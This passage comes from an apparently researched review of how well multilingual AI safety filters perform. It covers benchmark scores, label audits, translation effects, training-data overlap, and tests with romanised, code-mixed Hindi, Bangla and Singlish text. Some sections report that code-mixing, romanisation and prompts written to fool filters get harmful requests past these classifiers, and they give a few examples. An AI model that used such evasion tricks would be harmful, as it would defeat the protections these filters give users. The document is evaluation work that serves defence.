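| BabelGuard-7B, rule new to it, rule supplied | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| BabelGuard-7B, rule new to it, no rule supplied | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, rule supplied | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.61 |

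Giving BabelGuard the relevant rule adds only two points on prompts if it has trained on the rules, but 11 points on seed prompts and 13 on refined ones if the rule is new. The model can therefore use a written rule, which helps anyone who wants to change policy without retraining. But most of its lead over other models comes from training. On new rules it scores slightly below gpt-oss-safeguard, although the comparison is rough because gpt-oss-safeguard's figures cover all the rules.

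Even without seeing a new rule, BabelGuard scores 0.69 on refined prompts, compared with Qwen3Guard's 0.08. The held-out rules come from the same documents as the others, and the prompts come from the same templates, so the model has probably learned what a BabelSafe violation generally looks like. The smaller BabelGuard, with 1.5 billion parameters, supports this reading, since it never receives a rule yet scores 0.88 on refined prompts after training on BabelSafe alone. Adding 50,000 examples from PolyGuard's and CultureGuard's training data lowered its score to 0.70.

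This doesn't mean that BabelGuard memorised the test. Zhao and colleagues found no identical items across the two splits, and no near-duplicates when they read the 14 most similar pairs. They also say that handling an entirely new regulatory framework remains an open problem, which their experiment doesn't test.

The result for gpt-oss-safeguard is in some ways more encouraging. OpenAI released the model before BabelSafe came out, and it still reached 0.84 on refined prompts across 13 language settings. But there is no run without the rule, so we can't tell how much of the score comes from reading the policy and how much from the model's greater size and written reasoning.

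BabelGuard's lead on F1 may also overstate its advantage in deployment. On refined prompts, it catches 97% of violations but wrongly flags 19% of safe texts, while gpt-oss-safeguard catches 72% and wrongly flags a share that rounds to zero. If 1% of traffic were unsafe and these rates held, about 5% of BabelGuard's flags would be correct, compared with at least 59% of gpt-oss-safeguard's. On the simpler seed prompts, gpt-oss-safeguard has the higher false positive rate, at 27% compared with 6% for BabelGuard. A deployer would need to know whether its own safe texts are more like those in the refined prompts or the seed prompts.

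The scores for responses are harder to interpret because individual human annotators agreed with the dataset's response labels only 72.6% of the time. Both policy-conditioned models miss more than half of the responses labeled unsafe.

### HaloGuard 1.0 in Hindi and Thai

The clearest case of a good average hiding a bad failure is in *HaloGuard 1.0*, which evaluates a filter for chatbot prompts. The smaller of its two models, with 0.8 billion parameters, has a multilingual Macro F1 of 86.1. These are its results by language group, in percent, with a column added for the number of PolyGuardPrompts languages in each group:

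| Group | Languages | False positive rate | False negative rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 22.1 | 0.3 | 87.1 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 3 | 22.5 | 1.4 | 86.4 |
| Indic | 1 | 68.5 | 5.8 | 66.2 |
| Arabic-script | 1 | 22.9 | 2.0 | 85.9 |
| European | 10 | 16.2 | 1.0 | 89.8 |
| Southeast Asian | 1 | 62.7 | 8.7 | 66.6 |
| Published average | 17 | 23.9 | 1.9 | 86.1 |

The model wrongly flags more than two thirds of safe prompts in the Indic group and nearly two thirds in the Southeast Asian group.

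Which languages are these? The developers describe the table as an internal evaluation, separate from their results on PolyGuardPrompts, and their own data covers eight Indic and six Southeast Asian languages. The averages point to PolyGuardPrompts instead. Weighting each group by its number of languages in that test set gives a false positive rate of

(22.1 + 3 × 22.5 + 68.5 + 22.9 + 10 × 16.2 + 62.7) / 17 ≈ 23.9

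which is the published figure. The same weights reproduce the average F1 of 86.1 and, within rounding, the average false negative rate. They also reproduce the averages for the larger model, with four billion parameters. The language counts in HaloGuard's own data would give an average false positive rate of 34.8%, and a plain average of the six groups would give 35.8%. The two models' average F1 scores, 86.1 and 88.0, are also identical to the scores that the developers report for PolyGuardPrompts. They treat the match for the smaller model as two independent tests agreeing, but it is much more likely that there was only one test.

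If so, "Indic" means only Hindi and "Southeast Asian" means only Thai. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but a coincidence seems unlikely. The finding would then be narrower, because the table would contain no evidence about Tamil, Bengali, Vietnamese or Indonesian, but it would be just as serious for a service with many Hindi speakers.

The right baseline is the 22.1% in the table's English row, which comes from the same prompts as the other languages. The discussion in *HaloGuard 1.0* instead uses 4.3%, which comes from seven English test sets, and concludes that every other group is well above English. Compared with 22.1%, the Arabic-script group and the group of Chinese, Japanese and Korean are about level with English, the European languages do better, and Hindi and Thai are at about three times the English rate.

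The F1 of 66.2 for Hindi is worse than it looks. The published rates imply that about 43% of the test prompts are unsafe, so a filter that flagged everything would score about 60. Hindi and Thai also have little effect on the overall average, which would rise only from 86.1 to 88.7 without them.

If the game studio used this model, 700,000 of its million messages might be in Hindi. If 1% of those were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, the filter would wrongly flag about 475,000 safe messages, and just over 1% of its Hindi flags would be correct. The error rates on game chat could well be lower. But the developers trained the model on Hindi in its own script, and many players type it in Latin letters, so the test doesn't show whether the rates would be higher or lower.

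The developers blame the weaker results for Indic and Southeast Asian languages on the small share of harmful examples in their training data, 28.7% and 30.1% respectively, against 45.4% for English. This can't be the whole explanation, because the share is even smaller for the European languages (26.7%), the Arabic-script group (27.7%) and Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%), and those groups did fine. The choice of translation model doesn't explain the weaker results either. The developers used the same model for the Indic languages as for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and the same one for the Southeast Asian languages as for the European ones.

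The test doesn't seem to be at fault. On the same prompts, Joshi and colleagues measured an F1 of 83.0 in Hindi and 83.5 in Thai for PolyGuard-Qwen, and almost 78 in both for the CultureGuard model. The larger HaloGuard, with four billion parameters, is only a little better. It still wrongly flags 60.7% of safe Hindi prompts and 52.6% of safe Thai ones, and it misses more unsafe prompts in both languages than the smaller one. A higher threshold for Hindi would also reduce false flags but miss more unsafe prompts, and the studio would have to find out whether any threshold gives an acceptable balance.

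### Evidence that safety training transfers

Other models show that a gap this large is avoidable. IndicGuard, a guardrail model for Indian languages, has a gap of only about one point between English and ten Indic languages, which is evidence against the idea that Hindi or related languages are inherently difficult for a classifier. CREST, trained on 13 languages, transfers to 100, which matters for languages that have no safety data. Both results are for text in a single language, so they don't cover messages that mix Hindi and English.

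Joshi and colleagues compare two of their guardrail models, which use the same underlying language model but different safety data. The earlier model, trained on English data, had an F1 of 86.3 on English prompts in the CultureGuard set, 59.0 on Hindi prompts and 50.0 on Japanese prompts. The final CultureGuard model, trained on data in nine languages, scored 86.5, 84.1 and 85.4, so multilingual training removed nearly all of the gap between English and the other two languages without lowering the English score.

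They also varied the number of training languages and tested each version on 17 languages. With only English and Hindi, the average F1 on CultureGuard prompts was 79.1. Adding Arabic and Japanese raised it to 84.3, but going from four languages to 12 added only one more point. The pattern on PolyGuardPrompts was similar. A moderate variety of training languages seems to be enough for a model to generalize to others. However, the test languages outside the nine-language training set were ones like Italian, Korean, Russian and Finnish, which have plenty of text online, so the experiment is weaker evidence for languages with less, such as Hausa or Nepali.

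Training a guardrail model on more languages doesn't guarantee better performance in each one. HaloGuard's developers trained it on 46 languages, including Hindi and Thai, but it did worse in those two than the CultureGuard model, which was trained on nine. The studio can use a list of supported languages to choose which ones to test, but the list can't replace testing.

### Tests from the same source as the training data

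Several of the best scores in this section come from models tested on data made in the same way as their training data. Kumar and colleagues measured how much this helps by training one version of PolyGuard-Qwen on translated WildGuardMix data and another on real chatbot conversations. On PolyGuardPrompts, which consists of translated WildGuardMix data, the first version had an average F1 of 85.0 and the second 64.7. Both scored 74.6 on a group of other multilingual tests. The version trained on real conversations had slightly higher recall on the eight collections of toxic and harmful text (82.3 versus 79.8).

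A lead of 20 points on one test disappeared on the others. The translated training set was more than three times as large, but size alone should have helped on every test. Kumar and colleagues note that the other tests are somewhat closer to real conversations, which may have favoured the second version.

BabelGuard shows a smaller effect of the same kind. When Zhao and colleagues trained the larger model without the examples from PolyGuard's and CultureGuard's training data, its F1 on the CultureGuard test fell from 0.92 to 0.87 for prompts and from 0.92 to 0.80 for responses. On the four outside tests unrelated to either dataset, no score moved by more than two points. The model's score on PolyGuardPrompts responses didn't change either, so training on data from the same source as a test doesn't always raise the score on that test.

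Tests like these are useful for checking that training worked. If a model does badly on text much like its training data, there is little reason to expect it to do better elsewhere. When the items are the same in every language, the tests can also show that a model performs worse in one language than in others, or that an update has made it worse in one. They are weak evidence for choosing between two developers' models, because the developer whose data supplied the test has an advantage that may be larger than the real difference between the models.

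The studio could use this advantage itself. If it labelled a sample of its players' messages under its own rules, trained a filter on part of the sample and tested it on the rest, the training data, the test and the live traffic would all share a source. The filter's score would then be a reasonable forecast of its performance on live traffic, at least until the players or the rules changed.

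## Audits of benchmark labels, translations and overlap with training data

The benchmark scores discussed so far were calculated as if every label were correct. Some researchers have checked the labels, the translations, and whether test items appeared in the models' training data. Nearly all of this work concerns chatbot filters.

### Reviews of the labels

In 2026, HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 apparent errors that their prompt filter had made on English benchmarks. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, they checked each one against the filter's own written policy, which they call its constitution. They blamed the benchmark's label for 731 (51.5%) and the model for 648, and left 41 undecided. They judged the label wrong in 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the false alarms. The prompts they relabeled from harmful to safe include "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for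 world domination".

The new labels cut the smaller model's false negative rate from 9.5% to 3.1% and raised its F1 from 90.9 to 95.3. For example, if the model misses 95 of 1,000 prompts labelled harmful, and 66 of those are relabelled safe, 29 misses remain among 934 harmful prompts, a rate of 3.1%. The false positive rate also fell, from 4.3% to 3.2%, even though the developers changed few labels on false alarms. They explain that the relabelled misses now counted as safe prompts the model had correctly passed, so the false alarms were divided by a larger number of safe prompts.

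Reviewing only failures can only improve a score. The developers call these figures conservative because they didn't review every failure, but they didn't review the successes either. If the benchmark wrongly labels harmless jokes as harmful, the model has probably flagged some of them too, and each of those still counts as a success. Suppose 5% of the 905 prompts that the model caught in the example were harmless under its policy. Correcting those labels would add about 45 false alarms, which is more than the 29 remaining misses.

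The correct label also depends on the policy applied. One relabelled prompt asks how to "stalk" photos on Facebook, and the developers ruled it safe because looking at public photos is legal. A service with a rule against stalking could reasonably label it unsafe. The developers corrected only their own models' scores, so the 95.3 isn't comparable with the uncorrected scores of other filters.

*CourtGuard* (2026) reports errors in the opposite direction, where benchmarks labelled unsafe responses as safe. Its system uses language models to debate whether a chatbot's response breaks a written policy. When the system flagged a response that a benchmark called safe, three people reviewed it, and the research team changed the label if all three agreed that it was unsafe. The team changed 22 of 150 labels (14.67%) in a sample from BeaverTails and 39 of 270 (14.44%) in a sample from ToxicChat.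 In a third dataset, JailJudge, one response labelled safe explained how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs. The team ruled that this response broke the hazard standard used in the review, but it may not have broken JailJudge's own rules.

ToxicChat is also one of HaloGuard's benchmarks. Both teams could be right, since HaloGuard's developers judged prompts and CourtGuard's judged responses. But each team mostly found labelling errors whose correction makes its own system look better, as we'd expect when developers start from their system's disagreements with the labels and apply their preferred policy.

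A smaller check also casts doubt on HaloGuard's 3% figure for false alarms. *GLiGuard* (2026) reviews some of its own filter's errors on five benchmarks and attributes a substantial share of them to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels, including "safe" labels on prompts about covert poisoning and planned theft. It also reports real false alarms, in which the filter reacted to figurative uses of "punish" or "burn it down", the kind of language the game studio's players use all the time.

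For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), people reviewed 84 chatbot responses on which an automated judge and the original human label disagreed. The reviewers saw neither verdict, which removed one source of bias. They changed 18 of the 84 labels (21%), compared with 51.5% in HaloGuard's review, which covered different material.

Even a blind review of disputed items is a poor guide to the error rate of a whole benchmark, because wrong labels are more common among the items that good models fail. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, used models' answers to pick out suspicious questions and confirmed a wrong answer key for 23.8% of those it checked. The paper warns that this figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Similarly, in image recognition, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that 36% of the labels are wrong in ImageNet-Hard, a set of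 images that are difficult for models.

In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 32,460 items from nine guardrail datasets using a single list of 15 harm categories. Three language models labelled each item, and the team accepted their labels only if all three agreed on both the verdict and the categories. The models agreed on 20,133 items, and professional annotators decided the other 12,327.

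On the new labels, Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 of 80.2 and Llama Guard 3 had 69.9. After the team trained both models on part of the relabelled data, their scores rose to 91.3 and 90.5. The gap shrank from about ten points to less than one, so much of it probably came from where each developer had drawn the line between safe and unsafe. A studio that trains both models on labels based on its own rules could also see the gap between them shrink.

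### Labels made by language models

Zhao and colleagues used language models to label BabelSafe, then checked a sample of the labels against the judgements of native speakers recruited online. The speakers saw each text with the relevant rule and said whether the text broke it. For each of 13 language settings, ten people judged 20 texts of each of four types. On average, 81.6% of individual verdicts matched the benchmark's label. Agreement was highest on simple "seed" prompts, at 88.1%, and lowest on responses, at 72.6%.

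For comparison with the 81.6% agreement, someone guessing at random would match half the labels if half the sampled texts were unsafe. A mismatch can mean that either the label or the annotator is wrong, and majority votes help to separate the two. On responses, the majority matched the label for 82.7% of texts, with ties counted as mismatches. If every label were right and each annotator erred independently 27.4% of the time, the majority would have matched about 89%. The shortfall suggests that the disagreement is concentrated on particular texts, which may have wrong labels or may be hard to judge.

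The results for each language are much less certain. Agreement on responses ranges from 69.5% in Italian to 75.0% in Chinese, with each figure based on 200 verdicts on only 20 texts. If the majority verdict matched the label on 17 of 20 texts in one language, the 95% interval for the true share would be 64% to 95%. The sample could therefore miss a serious labelling problem in Turkish or Korean. BabelSafe does not include Hindi.

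The sample also contains only texts that at least four of the five labelling models agreed on. Mo and colleagues instead sent disputed texts to people, and those made up 38% of their data. Their rule was stricter, since a disagreement about the category alone made a text count as disputed, but the figure shows how much data a benchmark can lose by keeping only the easy cases.

A language model's labels also depend on its instructions. When Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o to label XSafety and MultiJail, they had it judge each prompt twice, once under Llama Guard 3's policy and once under the policy of an older NVIDIA filter. This produced two sets of reference labels for the same prompts. The method is a reasonable way to show how much a score depends on policy, but a filter's score can then change even if its verdicts stay the same.

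### What translation changes

Most multilingual test sets began as English text, and translation can change how harmful a text is while its label stays the same. HaloGuard's developers, who translated training data into 46 languages, give the most detailed account of how this happens. When simply told to translate, language models turned slang and terse requests into polished, formal sentences. The developers therefore had the model name the tone of the original before translating it, and they rejected translations that softened a harmful request or reduced it to a summary.

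One model refused, in Swahili, to translate a harmful prompt. An English keyword filter missed the refusal, which entered the data labelled as harmless. Refusals typically removed 5% to 20% of the harmful items in a language, probably not at random, since models are more likely to refuse the worst ones. More than 27% of one provider's Yoruba output was repetitive nonsense.

Automatic checks can fail in the languages where translations most need checking. In an Amharic trial, a manual review found 30 translations of harmful text to be accurate, but the checker rejected 29 of them. The developers then switched the checker off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, leaving only the tests for refusals and repetition.

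Human checks have covered better-resourced languages. For *MrGuard* (2025), people rated 100 machine-translated sentences each in Chinese, Russian and Arabic. A translation got 2 points if it kept both the label and the meaning, 1 if it kept only the label, and 0 if it lost the label. Average scores ranged from 1.75 to 1.98. The 1.75 could mean that a quarter of the translations in that language changed the meaning but kept the label. Comparing labels alone would not detect such changes, and neither would the back-translation check that Joshi and colleagues applied to the CultureGuard data.

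Some evidence suggests that mistranslation isn't the main reason for gaps between languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) examined XSafety and MultiJail and found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the language effects it measured. English was the least safe language for 22 of the study's model configurations, the opposite of what we'd expect if bad translations were the problem.

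Even a perfect translation covers only the harms in the English original. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) points out this limit, and its own categories include 25 kinds of harm for each country, based on local institutions, platforms and laws. Cultural cues can also change how offensive a text seems, as *CREST* (2025) acknowledges about its translated data. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) calls benchmarks that go beyond translated English prompts the field's most pressing need.

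Comparing translated and natively written versions of the same requests, with the same labels, would directly test whether translation affects guardrail performance. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* says that such a benchmark would settle the question. Existing comparisons differ in more than translation. For instance, PolyGuard-Qwen does much better on translated Thai prompts than on toxic tweets written in Thai, but the tweets also differ in content and labelling policy, so the gap can't be attributed to translation alone.

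### Public and unseen prompts

A model may also do well on a benchmark because it saw the items, or close copies of them, in training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) compared guardrail models on 1,300 English prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but got 33.8% of the new ones right. All nine models in the published comparison did worse on the new prompts.

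About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with ten of the new ones, so a filter that rarely flags anything gets a much higher accuracy on the public set. Young also gives each model's overall accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts, so we can estimate the share of harmful prompts each model caught in each set. The last column shows a range because Young doesn't list the results for the ten harmless new prompts separately.

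| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

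Llama Guard 3's 26-point drop seems to come entirely from the mix of prompts, because the model caught about one in five harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard's drop is real, and the new set's margin of error (8.2 points either way, according to Young) is also far too small to explain it.

Memorisation is one possible cause, but the greater difficulty of the new prompts is at least as plausible. The public prompts mostly ask for something harmful outright, while the new ones put the request in a professional setting such as research or business. Young wrote them to get past filters and acknowledges that this may have biased the result. Some of the new prompts are also debatable as violations. One asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access or information), which a filter could reasonably allow. Young says the data can't prove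 contamination.

Later tests haven't settled the matter. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports that one attack detector had a perfect F1 of 1.000 on 50 items that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 unseen ones. But the unseen items were of a different kind, so the detector may have failed because it wasn't built to find them. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Fomin in which ordinary test splits inflated AUC (how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless texts) by up to 8.4 points compared with tests on a dataset left out of training.

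Mo and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of this type. They trained several filters on seven of their nine relabelled sources, then tested them on held-out items from those seven and on the other two, ToxicChat and an OpenAI moderation set. Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 was 91.3 on the seven training sources and 36.9 on the two new ones. Llama Guard 3's F1 fell from 90.5 to 66.1, so the ranking of the two models reversed. Unsafe items may be rarer in the new sources, which alone would lower F1, and accuracy fell much less, from 89.0% to 81.5% for Qwen3Guard. But all nine sources were labelled by the same procedure, and the test items from the training sources were not in the training data. A filter can evidently perform much worse on a new source without having memorised the old one.

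Developers usually look for contamination by searching for word sequences that appear in both the training and the test data. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) reports no shared sequences of ten or more words for its guardrail. This rules out copied items but not paraphrases or translations. Translations matter for multilingual tests because a guardrail trained on the English original of a Hindi test item would probably have an advantage on that item, even though the two texts share almost no words.

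### Effects on scores and rankings

These faults push scores in different directions:

| Fault | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels on items that the filter judges correctly | Too low |
| Translation removes the harm but the label stays "unsafe" | Too low |
| Developers correct labels only where their filter failed | Too high |
| Benchmark leaves out items on which labellers disagree | Too high for live use |
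| Translation turns slang into clean, formal text | Probably too high for live use |
| Training data contains test items or close copies | Too high |

Random labelling errors have little effect on rankings. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong at random, and that two filters correctly classify 96% and 92% of items. The better filter will agree with 0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.05 = 91.4% of the labels, and the other with 87.8%. Both scores are too low, but the better filter is still ahead, by 3.6 points instead of 4. The errors favour neither filter, although the order could still reverse by chance on a small test set.

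Benchmark faults change rankings when they help some models more than others. A strict labelling policy favours strict filters, and overlap with training data favours models trained on the overlapping data. Models can also exploit accidental clues, such as one that *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) found in a benchmark that pairs images with text. The safe images were photographs from a standard collection and the unsafe ones came from the web, so file metadata alone predicted the label. The ranking of 14 models changed on a subset where image size no longer predicted the label, with a correlation of 0.71 between the old and new rankings.

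In text benchmarks, features such as a response's length or tone can hint at its label. Zhao and colleagues generated BabelSafe's safe and unsafe responses by different methods, so they added 1,000 safe responses rewritten to match unsafe ones in length, tone and format.

The studio could audit a Hindi test set before relying on it. Two Hindi-speaking moderators would relabel a random sample under the studio's rules, without seeing the original labels or the filter's verdicts. The sample has to include items the filter got right, because a review of failures would miss them.

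## Experiments with code-mixed, romanised and dialect text

Translated benchmarks contain almost no code-mixed, romanised or dialect text. Several experiments have used such text, mostly to test chatbot filters. In the best-controlled one, romanisation caused two of the three guardrail models to miss far more harmful text than code-mixing did.

### A harmless sentence in Hinglish

Suppose a player types "Are yaar, main to is boss ko maar hi nahi pa raha", which means "Oh man, I just can't manage to kill this boss" (an opponent in the game). The only English word is "boss", but five of the Hindi words look English: "are" (hey), "main" (I), "is" (this), and "to" and "hi", which add emphasis.

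A language model first splits the text into tokens. Common words usually get their own token, and rare ones break into pieces, so "boss" may stay whole while "maar" (hit or kill) becomes something like "ma" and "ar". In Devanagari, Hindi's own script, the same word is मार, which has different tokens. The model can apply what it learned about मार to "maar" only if its training connected the two. *CREST* attributes its filter's unsteady results in Icelandic to fragmented words, even though Icelandic uses Latin letters.

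Romanised Hindi has no standard spelling, which adds to the problem. Players also write "nahi" (not) as "nahin", "nhi" or "nai", and a model that misses this word reverses the meaning. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) draws on earlier work in describing unstandardised spelling and scarce mixed-language training data as persistent difficulties with Hinglish.

Some services detect a message's language to choose a filter or threshold. Half of the twelve words in the example look like common English words, so a detector that must choose one language could easily choose English. If it chooses Hindi, the message may go to a filter whose Hindi training data was all in Devanagari. Labelling the language of each word separately is better, but requires suitable training data. *A Two-Way Street* (Mazumder and Anil, 2026), a survey of work on code-mixing, cites a word-level detector for Spanish–English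 text that had an F1 of 92.2 when trained only on Wikipedia, compared with 98.4 for a supervised one.

Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Here Nor There*, studied how multilingual encoders, a type of language model often used for classification, represent Hinglish. They tested whether each model's internal representation of a sentence was closest to that of the correct translation among 11 candidates. XLM-R, the encoder CREST is built on, matched English with Devanagari Hindi 57% of the time, English with Hinglish 51%, and Devanagari Hindi with Hinglish only 39%. Guessing would give 9%. The models also gave more weight to the English words in a Hinglish sentence than to the Hindi ones. That could matter for the threat about the game's server, where the English words are harmless and the threatening words, "maar dunga" (I'll kill), are Hindi.

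### Code-switched test sets

In 2025, Kumar and colleagues tested 11 filters on two sets of code-switched text. CSRT, a set for testing chatbots with harmful requests, consists of machine-made prompts that can combine up to ten languages. The other set is a modified version of Aegis, which was originally in English and also exists in a fully translated version. These are the F1 scores of four of the filters:

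| Model | CSRT, English | CSRT, mixed | Aegis, English | Aegis, translated | Aegis, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 94.1 | 88.6 | 87.9 | 83.0 | 85.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.7 | 79.8 | 67.4 | 62.2 | 66.9 |
| MD-Judge | 91.2 | 50.0 | 83.0 | 42.5 | 74.1 |
| Google's text moderation | 83.1 | 82.2 | 74.5 | 73.6 | 72.9 |

On Aegis, 10 of the 11 filters did better on the mixed version than on the translated one, probably because the mixed version keeps some of the original English, which a filter trained mainly on English can still process. MD-Judge gained more than 30 points on the mixed version of Aegis, but it lost 41 points on CSRT, where a prompt may combine several languages. The effect of mixing therefore depends on which languages are combined and how much of the text the filter can already process.

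Two columns seem to be swapped in the table by Kumar and colleagues, which gives DuoGuard, a small multilingual filter, an F1 of 89.3 on mixed CSRT prompts under one labelling policy and 52.3 under another. DuoGuard scored about 89 under both policies on the English part of MultiJail, which appears to contain the same prompts as the English part of CSRT, and *CREST* reports 53.1 for it on mixed CSRT. Mixing therefore lowers DuoGuard's F1 by about 36 points.

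The smaller CREST model scored 93.2 on CSRT, compared with 90.6 for PolyGuard-Qwen in the same test. CREST was trained on text in 13 languages, none of it deliberately mixed. It scored almost the same, 93.4, on MultiJail, where each prompt is in one language. A filter trained on several languages separately can apparently recognise harm in text that mixes them. But CSRT, like MultiJail, is a collection of harmful requests and barely penalises wrong flags, so a high score doesn't show whether CREST would wrongly flag the sentence about the boss.

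### One prompt in three written forms

Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaShield*, separated the effect of mixing from that of romanisation. They took 2,049 test prompts in Bangla, of which 1,351 were unsafe, and made two further versions of each. For the romanised version, a language model changed only the script. For the mixed version, software replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones and left the rest in Bangla script. The table shows the percentage of unsafe prompts that each system labelled safe:

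| System | Bangla script | Romanised | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndicGuard (4B) | 30.3 | 62.9 | 32.3 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen (7B) | 32.7 | 60.4 | 35.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 57.3 | 51.8 | 60.1 |
| Six general language models, average | 47.0 | 63.4 | 49.1 |
| BanglaShield classifier (0.24B) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Code-mixing raised the guardrail models' miss rates by only two to three points, while romanisation roughly doubled them for PolyGuard-Qwen and IndicGuard. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores between 0.84 and 0.86 on user prompts in eight Indian languages, but even scores this high are weak evidence of how well a model handles messages in Latin letters.

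Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful prompts after romanisation. It may have detected harm more accurately, or it may have flagged more prompts of every kind, harmful or not. The published results for the three guardrail models include only missed harm, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

The miss rates in all three forms partly reflect the filters' policies. About 23% of the unsafe prompts are insults or other offensive remarks without a request for harmful help, and some chatbot filters allow these by design. But these policies don't explain the gaps between forms, because each form has the same prompts and labels.

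Kabir and colleagues mixed the languages by replacing words, which can ignore grammar, and they acknowledge that this doesn't reproduce the constraints of natural mixing. Applied to the player's complaint, the method might produce "Are yaar, I to this boss ko maar hi not pa raha", which a Hindi speaker would be unlikely to write. The small effect of mixing in this experiment may therefore not hold for real Hinglish or its Bangla equivalent. A single model produced the romanised versions, probably with more regular spelling than real messages have, so romanisation could do even more damage in practice.

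General language models varied much more than the averages show. As a classifier, Gemma 4 missed 47.4% of unsafe prompts in Bangla script and 49.1% in Latin letters, while Command A+ missed 49.2% and 87.8%. In *Indi-RomCoM* (2026), most of the general models tested scored below 50% at detecting toxicity in romanised Indian languages mixed with English.

A harmful prompt that a guardrail misses doesn't always lead to a harmful answer. When Command A+ acted as the chatbot, it rarely complied with romanised harmful requests, apparently because it didn't understand them. This doesn't protect people on social platforms or in games, who can understand the romanised threats they read.

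### Mixed prompts written by people

*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) provides a test with natural mixing. The researchers worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India, where participants exposed faults in image generators by writing prompts that made them produce harmful or culturally offensive pictures. Participants could use whichever languages they preferred and weren't asked to mix them to get past a text filter. About a fifth of the prompts switch language within a sentence.

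The researchers ran the mixed prompts through two filters, Google's ShieldGemma and Perspective API. They then translated the non-English parts into English with Google Translate and ran the prompts again:

| Verdict on the mixed prompt | Verdict on the English version | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 92.97% | 74.10% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 1.57% | 4.97% |
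| Unsafe | Unsafe | 3.33% | 15.66% |

ShieldGemma flagged 5.46% of the English versions, but 39% of those passed in code-mixed form. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that mixing can get prompts past a safety filter. For example, "A man serving raw pork in a masjid" passed, but was flagged as unsafe when "mosque" replaced "masjid".

But almost as often, the filters flagged a mixed prompt and not its English translation. For example, a request for a picture of a man holding "igiya" was flagged as unsafe, but not when the Hausa word was translated as "rope". Because the changes in the two directions largely cancelled out, the overall rates were similar. ShieldGemma flagged 4.90% of the mixed prompts and 5.46% of the English ones, and Perspective flagged 20.63% and 20.93%.

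Some of these changes might have happened with any rewording. A control could replace "mosque" with another English expression and count how many verdicts change. The comparison also has no human labels for the text of the prompts, so it doesn't show which of two conflicting verdicts was right. The large share of prompts that ShieldGemma classified as safe in both forms isn't necessarily a failure, because participants' training steered them towards prompts that looked harmless as text.

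### RabakBench and Singlish

Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore, borrows from Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes RabakBench, which has 1,341 Singlish texts and their translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, or 5,364 items in all.

RabakBench's Singlish texts come from three sources: comments from local web forums, such comments rewritten as chatbot-style requests, and texts written by language models to fool existing filters. For the third source, one model wrote Singlish texts while another analysed the filters' mistakes and suggested improvements. The team kept texts that a filter wrongly flagged or wrongly passed, and a person removed those that made no sense or didn't fit local usage. The smallest of the three sources supplied 293 texts, so at least a fifth of the Singlish texts were kept because a filter misjudged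 them.

The search for failures targeted five filters. Four of them are also among the 13 systems in the final test: OpenAI's moderation service, AWS Bedrock Guardrails, Azure AI Content Safety and Llama Guard 3. This puts these four at a disadvantage against systems such as Qwen3Guard, whose mistakes were not used to choose the items.

Six people fluent in Singlish first labelled 50 texts. The team compared six language models against these labels, chose the three that agreed best, and used those models' majority vote to label the whole set. Agreement with the human consensus was between 0.68 and 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. The labelling policy is broad, and its examples of unsafe text include swearing about a long queue, which many services would allow.

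GPT-4o mini then translated the texts, guided by 20 expert-checked examples per language. Human raters gave 200 of the translations an average of 4.09 out of 5 in Malay, 3.83 in Chinese and 2.49 in Tamil. Even the checked Tamil examples scored only 3.30. Chua and colleagues note that slang and swearing are hard to translate into Tamil because it has no equivalent for some Hokkien and Malay loanwords. They also note that only two people rated the Tamil.

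These are the F1 scores of eight systems:

| System | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 |
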